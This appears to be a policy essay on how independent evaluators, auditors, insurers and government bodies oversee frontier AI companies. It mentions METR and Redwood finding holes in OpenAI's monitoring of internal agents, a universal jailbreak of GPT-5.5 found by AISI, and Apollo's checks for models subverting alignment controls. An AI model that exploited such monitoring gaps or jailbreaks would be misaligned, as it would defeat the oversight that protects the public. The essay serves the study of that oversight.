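The strongest argument for letting evaluators in may come from one sentence in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The public version acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. In it, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

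METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that an indicator was within 2% of the threshold, or that the company thought it might already have crossed it. Noticing the difference required seeing both the public and private versions.

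METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing separately that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's review came out on 5 November, and an early-warning threshold is much less useful if outsiders find out almost four months later that a company may have crossed it.

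METR had already criticised Anthropic in print. In its review of the February risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The February report rested heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Later reviews partly filled this gap.

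Anthropic invited METR back three months after that review and showed it more. This is some evidence that a critical evaluator can keep its access, though it comes from one evaluator and one company. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator that softened its report to stay welcome would also be hard for outsiders to tell apart from one that had found little to criticise.

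### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work with the company as "embedded assessors" in quite different jobs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned and under control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring of its models.

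The fourth assessor is Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) rightly remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it hardly makes Goodfire a judge of OpenAI.

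None of this amounts to the access Altman promised in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

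Evaluators' access to employees is also limited. Apollo's staff can talk to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". An employee with bad news may also be reluctant to share it if the company has to know about the conversation first.

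Even when an employee talks, Apollo can't publish what it learns unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if the logs confirmed it. If it couldn't get the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule reasonably guards against engineers' mistakes and rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block any statement that Apollo can't prove by other means.

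OpenAI's redaction terms are similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

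Transluce's terms also bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This could be the most important restriction, because METR's finding about Anthropic depended heavily on unreleased models, and Transluce could not publish a comparable finding about OpenAI. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will at least see them. Disputes about access or redactions can go to the same committee.

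OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and for cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. The case of the METR employee with the job offer shows why such a rule is useful. The protocols also provide for a delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked for a delay in September, when it included time to fix problems among its principles for outside assessors. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but for a finding about the company's honesty or priorities, it mostly gives the company time to prepare its answer.

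OpenAI told the critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims.

There is a good case for starting small. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but he also thinks people should be glad of the programme because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations. A six-week pilot can also uncover practical problems before a larger team arrives, though this argument depends on the second stage being larger than the first. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access, but they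 have not settled the details. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from the promise.

### A standard written by evaluators

An evaluator that negotiates alone is in a weak position, because the company can choose a less demanding one. The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set common terms in a standard called AEF-1. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it. SecureBio is also one of Anthropic's evaluators.

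AEF-1 requires that the company being evaluated have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. Evaluators must complete a checklist that covers, for example, whether staff on the evaluation also work for the company or its direct competitors.

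The Forum's September letter, which cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms, also sets conditions on payment and publication. Evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, and should have no other significant business with frontier developers. They should keep full editorial control. Companies should redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and should have to finish within a set time.

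| Condition in the Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| No payment that depends on findings | No payment, but free tokens | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Internal data, with no use of unreleased models | Transluce gets selected models and tests |
| Candid one-on-one talks with relevant staff | About fifteen interviews | Apollo can speak freely only with approved staff |
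| Redaction only to protect critical interests | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential or non-public information |

The evaluators come closest to meeting the letter's terms on payment, which they control, and fall furthest short on access and redaction, which the companies control. Even the letter might have allowed many of Anthropic's redactions, because it makes an exception for intellectual property.

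The letter deserves the same scrutiny as any other judge's rules. Its signatories include the heads of evaluation organisations, which would get more work and influence if companies accepted it. Other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have a less obvious stake in whether companies accept it.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 makes clearly captured evaluations look independent. He imagines an evaluator who co-founded an AI company, gave his shares to his sister, and now takes money from a charity run by their father, whom the siblings had asked to invest in the company. The company offers the evaluator a lucrative job while he is assessing it. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

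He is right that the checklist misses recent employment and job offers. Someone who left OpenAI last month, or has an offer from it, can truthfully answer that they don't work there now. METR's checklist for the Anthropic assessment recorded "No" even though a team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic. But METR disclosed those discussions elsewhere in the report, and AEF-1's general rule on potential conflicts would cover a job offer on any natural reading.

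The general rule is weaker than a specific question because it lets evaluators decide what counts as a conflict. In an example from Bak-Coleman, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his recent employment at OpenAI. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar period.

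The text of AEF-1 also supports Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so, though it requires disclosure of the rival's stake. His example is Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. He accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire has a reason to be hard on OpenAI, which would make its praise of OpenAI more convincing and its criticism less so. But Goodfire also has a reason to please OpenAI, whose researchers are the main users of its findings. Readers would need to know about both ties to interpret what Goodfire publishes.

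He objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules he quotes cover control by the evaluated company, competitors' stakes and staff employment. A donor's shares would be covered only by the general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and an evaluator might not know what its donors own. METR refuses company money, but a donor with shares in Anthropic could still gain or lose from METR's verdict.

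It isn't clear what verdict such a donor would want. Bak-Coleman calls METR's work the "pre-IPO assessment" of Anthropic, meaning it came before the company sold shares to the public. The finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before alarmed people worried about safety, but an investor might read it as good news. Full disclosure of donors' holdings would help, though readers would still have to work out which way any bias ran.

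His last objection, that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' desire for future access, seems to me the most serious, because better disclosure can't fix it. An evaluator that discloses its hope to return, as METR in effect did, still has that hope. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate over unflattering findings and asks for funding that would continue if they did, but it can't make a company invite an evaluator back.

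Bak-Coleman's first post was about the ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry, and people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. The evaluators' own practices are a better answer. METR has rules on money and gifts. Transluce has its own independence policy and will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. These practices don't remove the evaluators' dependence on the companies, but they make it much easier to see where it might have affected their work.

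### What an invited evaluator can establish

Evaluators are most credible when they report a specific fault, since one well-documented example is enough to show that it exists. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and no restriction on the rest of their access could make that finding false. Whether the company has fixed the fault has to be checked separately. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

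Evaluators can also judge whether a company's argument follows from its evidence, and whether its public statements match its private ones. Readers can sometimes check part of this work themselves. For example, anyone who knows that Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" can see why that is wrong without trusting METR.

An estimate is less credible when other researchers can't see the evidence behind it. METR's twofold figure is still somewhat credible because METR has criticised Anthropic before, took no payment and published reasons the figure might be wrong. But another team can't repeat the analysis without the same access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face also has an interest here, as it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

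The hardest thing for an invited evaluator to show is that nothing has gone wrong. Among other claims, Apollo will assess the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose it checked 1,000 records chosen at random from a million, could recognise every attempt, and found none. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 attempts. If OpenAI chose the records, Apollo couldn't calculate an upper limit and could honestly report only that it had found no subversion in the records it saw.

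Evaluators can't support claims about matters the company has kept out of scope, such as how Anthropic divides its computing power. They also can't find something a company is determined to hide, because they can't compel it to disclose anything. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get METR's report. He endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the rest.

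Outside evaluators also can't yet say which company behaves best. METR spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's research, while Transluce will spend six on OpenAI's tests, under different rules about what it may publish. A company that lets evaluators in will tend to receive more published criticism than one that keeps them out, so a simple count of bad findings would favour the most secretive companies.

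## Should AI companies choose and pay the auditors that certify them?

Evaluators who work by invitation can't examine a company that refuses them, but a law could require developers to admit a verifier. In the leading proposals of this kind, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether developers achieve it. The IVOs choose their own methods and compete for developers' business. In some versions, a certified developer also gets some protection in court.

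AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits the idea to Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball. In Hadfield's version, "regulatory markets", AI developers must pay government-licensed private regulators to oversee them. Ball compares his version, "private governance", to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit run by Hadfield's co-author Andrew Freedman, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

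Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that detailed rules would soon be outdated. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the federal FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Freedman, in a statement from Fathom, says a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes will work.

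Competition rewards verifiers for pleasing their customers, the developers. A developer whose verifier misses a danger gets its certificate sooner and more cheaply, while most of the harm would fall on other people. The government therefore has to supply the pressure to be rigorous, through the licence.

### How the laws and bills differ

The most detailed scheme is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and the House referred it to two committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027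 unless it passes first. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a separate Senate bill had stalled by late September.

Connecticut has gone furthest. Its consumer protection department will run a pilot and may approve up to five verifiers, according to OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis by the state legislature's research office. The verifiers will check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, which is much broader than catastrophic risk. Fathom notes that taking part is voluntary. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years and let companies earn seals of approval. BABL AI, an audit firm, says it will start on 1 July 2027.

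| Scheme | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | Who approves verifiers | What certification earns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | The developer | Not specified for IVOs | Commerce Department, by licence | Compliance with the act, with no liability shield | Introduced July 2026, not enacted |
| SB 813 (California) | The developer | The developer | State attorney general | A shield from tort liability (liability for harm to others) | Failed in 2026 |
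| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | The developer | The developer | Consumer protection department | Help in court, short of a full shield | Enacted May 2026, pilot starts July 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft (federal) | The developer | The developer may pay | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves | Compliance with the act | Leaked October 2026, under revision |

In every row of the table, the developer picks its verifier. AI Frontiers sees the central flaw of the IVO schemes as developers both choosing and paying their verifiers.

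The FRONTIER Act directly addresses payment only for the yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, which it requires in addition to the IVO's assessment. The developer may pay that auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs has no such clause. Commerce would write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry. An IVO whose only income came from three or four developers would seem to fail that test, unless Commerce decided that fees don't count. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether IVOs are really independent.

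Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would also let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. TechCrunch objected that it wasn't clear how this condition would stop payments from influencing the evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, because an auditor that receives the same fee for a pass and a fail still wants the company to hire it again next year.

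The more important difference between the two bills is the licence. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators certify themselves and Commerce can never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A licence can't stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier, but it limits how much they gain by it. Suppose Commerce refused a licence to any verifier that would pass more than 40% of deficient companies. A deficient company that hired the most lenient licensed verifier would then pass 40% of the time, compared with 90% if it could hire the friendly judge described earlier.

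Both bills require a report to Commerce within 72 hours if an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, but they differ on what Commerce can do next. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model by emergency order. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules that will govern it, and Hashim thinks its business interests won out. But he also thinks the draft handles company security and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. Anthropic defended the bill as a set of sensible policies it had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the part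 that overrides state laws.

### Who sets the standard?

An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises or whether those promises are good enough. Illinois, the first state to require independent audits according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), chose the former, which is easier. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the Illinois audits confirm compliance with the companies' own standards, so a company with a weak safety framework could pass by following it. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, unless Congress overrides the requirement first, as the FRONTIER Act would.

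IVOs would have the harder task of judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The FRONTIER Act defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An IVO would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a deadly cyberattack. Technical skill helps estimate both, but how much risk the public should bear for a given benefit is a political question. The claim that the government sets the outcome and the verifier only measures it therefore looks weak here.

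In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Encode AI and others asked that the government itself set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this request. Each IVO would propose a plan with its own tests and methods, and Commerce would have to find every element adequate before granting a licence. The government's control over the standards would depend on whether Commerce had staff who could spot a weak plan.

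### What an auditor can certify today

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers can tell how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust.

At AAL-1, which they considered the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. It might test whether a model helps with cyberattacks but accept the company's word that customers use the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. It could read governance records and interview staff, for example. An AAL-3 auditor would make even fewer assumptions and examine all relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough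 to change the audit's conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as the use of interviews and internal data, but it covered one subject rather than the company's risks as a whole.

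If no auditor can yet rule out serious deception, the law should limit the legal protection that certification provides. Otherwise, a company that hid evidence from its verifier might gain a liability shield against the lawsuits most likely to uncover that evidence. Any shield would need an exception for companies that mislead their verifiers. Connecticut's more modest benefit is safer because a court can still hear the case.

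Certificates can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so they want each finding to come with stated conditions and lapse when those no longer hold. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that decides its earlier approval is no longer valid must report this within seven days.

The paper's co-authors include Ball and staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. Some of these organisations would probably gain work or influence if audits became compulsory. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's case for auditing, but less so about its claim that the best kinds of audit don't yet work.

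### Arthur Andersen and the auditor of auditors

Financial audits are the best-known compulsory audits that clients pay for. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in late 2001, wiping out thousands of jobs and pensions, and Andersen collapsed the following year. The partners who handled Enron had a reason to keep its business, even though the firm had a strong incentive to protect its reputation.

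Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, and can fine or bar firms. It inspects samples of the largest firms' work every year and of smaller firms' work at least every three years. Its funding comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. The same law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, though the board now polices it.

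Even that overseer was vulnerable to conflicts of interest. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly for obtaining confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and altering past audit work. Some of the information came from people who had left the board for KPMG. Inspectors who hope to work for the firms they inspect have the same conflict of interest as auditors who hope to work for their clients.

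Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would do this job itself. It could order a fresh assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings but wouldn't have to, whereas the repeat readings in Gujarat were routine.

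The FRONTIER Act also makes IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. The only exception is for deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity has a practical rationale, since no audit firm could pay for a catastrophe out of its fees, and few would apply for a licence if they had to. But it means the main penalty for careless work is losing the licence. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. If only two or three IVOs existed, officials might hesitate to close one and leave its clients without a verifier.

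### Taking the choice away from the company

Random assignment is the most direct remedy, and it was part of the package of reforms that made Gujarat's audits more honest. It would work even in a tiny market. With three IVOs, each would have a one-in-three chance of being assigned the same developer next time, and a lenient report would not improve that chance. However, developers would have to show their secrets to a succession of firms, and each new firm would need time to learn how the company works. Assigning an IVO for a fixed term of a few years would reduce both problems. Individual reviewers might still hope for jobs at the company, so cooling-off periods would remain necessary.

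Koivula and Tlaie propose paying assessors from a common fund, to which each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025 they estimated that this would raise $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large listed companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies. Because the percentage is fixed, a company couldn't cut the budget after a harsh report. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to launch the fund, and they don't say that the law should compel companies to contribute. A company that disliked its assessments could therefore threaten to leave, which a compulsory levy would prevent.

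A regulator could also collect the money and hire the verifiers itself. The FRONTIER Act already lets Commerce charge large developers for the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend that fee to cover IVOs. Verifiers would then no longer depend on the companies for business, but an administration could reward or punish a company through its choice of verifier. Random assignment would guard against that too.

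Philanthropic funding avoids both problems and already supports METR. But Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support a large assessment system, and donors can have a stake in the verdict. It seems better suited to work that no law requires, such as checking the official verifiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, along with AI companies, investors and insurers, fund public assessments of audit quality.

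If Congress could change only one thing, it should probably change who chooses the verifier. A company that picks its own can find a lenient one even if somebody else pays, as the earlier calculation showed.

### Insurers as judges

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to IVOs, so that whoever assesses a developer's risks has its own money at stake. Combining inspection with insurance is an old idea. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, which now certifies products ranging from vehicles to medical devices.

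An insurer loses money if it misjudges a developer's safeguards in either direction, whereas an auditor that depends on the developer's fees suffers mainly for being too strict. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion. If the safeguards are sound, the chance of a full loss is 1 in 500 a year, which costs the insurer an average of $2 million a year. If they are deficient, the chance is 1 in 100 and the average cost is $10 million a year. An insurer that wrongly judges the safeguards sound and charges $3 million will lose an average of $7 million a year. One that wrongly judges them deficient will quote perhaps $12 million and lose the client to a more accurate rival.

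The argument weakens for the largest disasters because the insurer pays only up to its limit. For example, a precaution might cost $10 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would prevent $90 million of expected harm a year but save an insurer with a $1 billion limit only $900,000, so the insurer wouldn't offer a discount large enough to pay for it. Higher limits would help, but no insurer could cover the worst cases, and one faulty model could cause losses for many clients at once. Koivula and Tlaie also think the systemic and global nature of AI risks makes them much harder to insure than car accidents. Insurance might still prevent some catastrophes, since many precautions against small accidents also help against large ones.

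Insurers also lack data. They normally price a risk from past claims, and AI has produced no catastrophic ones. If four deficient developers operated for five years, each with the 1-in-100 annual risk above, there would be an 82% chance of no full loss. For four sound developers, the chance would be 96%. Insurers could therefore learn little from a clean record about which kind of developer they were covering.

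Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would provide one. On this view, insurance depends on independent verification and can't replace it. The two ideas fit together better if the insurer hires the verifier, because the insurer wants to know the truth, at least about losses it would have to pay.

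Competition for clients could weaken an insurer's incentive to assess risk carefully. A developer that must buy insurance will look for the cheapest and least intrusive policy, and the cheapest insurer may be the one that has most underestimated the risk. It could collect premiums for years before a loss exposed the mistake, and by then the managers who sold the policy might have collected their bonuses and left. A lax insurer eventually pays for its error only if it has enough capital, so regulators would have to make sure insurers hold enough to cover their losses.

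Insurance also works only where the law makes developers pay for the harm they cause. *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) describes it as a complement to clear tort liability, not a replacement. An insurer has little reason to investigate a danger its client can't be sued over. A liability shield like the one in SB 813 would therefore give insurers less reason to examine certified developers, and the public would depend more on the verifiers those developers had chosen.

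## Are government regulators and testing institutes independent enough?

Government officials don't depend on a developer's fees, so they avoid the main conflict of interest that affects auditors hired by companies. But they answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons for wanting an AI company to look good or bad.

Two kinds of government body judge frontier developers. A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, can order a company to hand over documents or change a product, and can fine it. A testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines models by agreement with the company and has no power to act on what it finds.

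### Three government bodies

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, the AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order the company to correct a problem, and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, and that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

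For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be €1.5 billion. If releasing a model early earned it an extra €2 billion, it would still gain €500 million after paying the fine. The power to restrict access is therefore probably the more serious threat, because it takes away the revenue.

Staffing is the obvious weakness. Just before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Stein and colleagues' estimate for a large jurisdiction was in the hundreds.

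The office has barely begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the office to be more active. That was in July, when the office could not yet enforce the rules, so its response to the next such incident will be a fairer test. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, so unlike Apollo's team at OpenAI, it can hear from employees whom the company has not approved.

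AISI depends on what companies choose to show it, but they have shown it a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small group of mostly American organisations, and AISI was one of the few included from outside the United States.

The American centre is in much worse shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as President Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". One director lasted only days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been filling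 in since. The centre has stopped publishing its research.

Congress could make the centre's position more secure. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

| Body | Power over companies | Access | Known resources | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
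| AI Office (EU) | Can demand documents, order corrections, restrict models and fine | By legal right | 36 staff in its evaluation unit | European Commission |
| AISI (UK) | None | By agreement, often before release | About $80 million a year | UK government |
| CAISSI (US) | None | By agreement | $10 million a year | Commerce Department and, informally, a White House office |

### The test of GPT-5.5

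AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how much a skilled institute can find out without legal powers, and the limits on what it can do. AISI judged the model the best in the world at individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic had withheld Mythos, which had similar abilities, from the general public, but OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from unvetted users.

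AISI tested those safeguards too. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it is supposed to refuse. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not confirm this because it was unable to properly test the final configuration. OpenAI had no obligation to delay the release until AISI could do so.

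The evidence for the flaw is much stronger than the evidence for the fix, as it was with the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring. The evidence for the fix comes from OpenAI and testers working for OpenAI. Blocking the known jailbreaks also doesn't show that there are no others, and experts who found one in six hours might well find a second. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word. He also acknowledged that the new safeguards might be sound, and that OpenAI monitored users and banned suspicious accounts as further protection.

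Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, cites the same test as an example of outside scrutiny working, because AISI found a jailbreak and published it. He has a point, since AISI relies on OpenAI's goodwill for access and still published an unfavorable result, which makes its other findings more believable. But AISI can't insist on a retest, so it can only report on the version it saw. The AI Office could now demand access to the final version of a similar model and test it in time, if it had enough staff.

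### Who can fire a regulator?

In the US, Congress traditionally protected regulators from politics by limiting the president's grounds for dismissing them. Under the law that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt tried to fire one over ideological disagreements, but the Supreme Court upheld the protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935 (McGraw Hill, *Trump v. Slaughter Supreme Court Ruling Explained*, 2026). A president could still choose new commissioners when terms ended, but couldn't fire a sitting one for an unwelcome decision.

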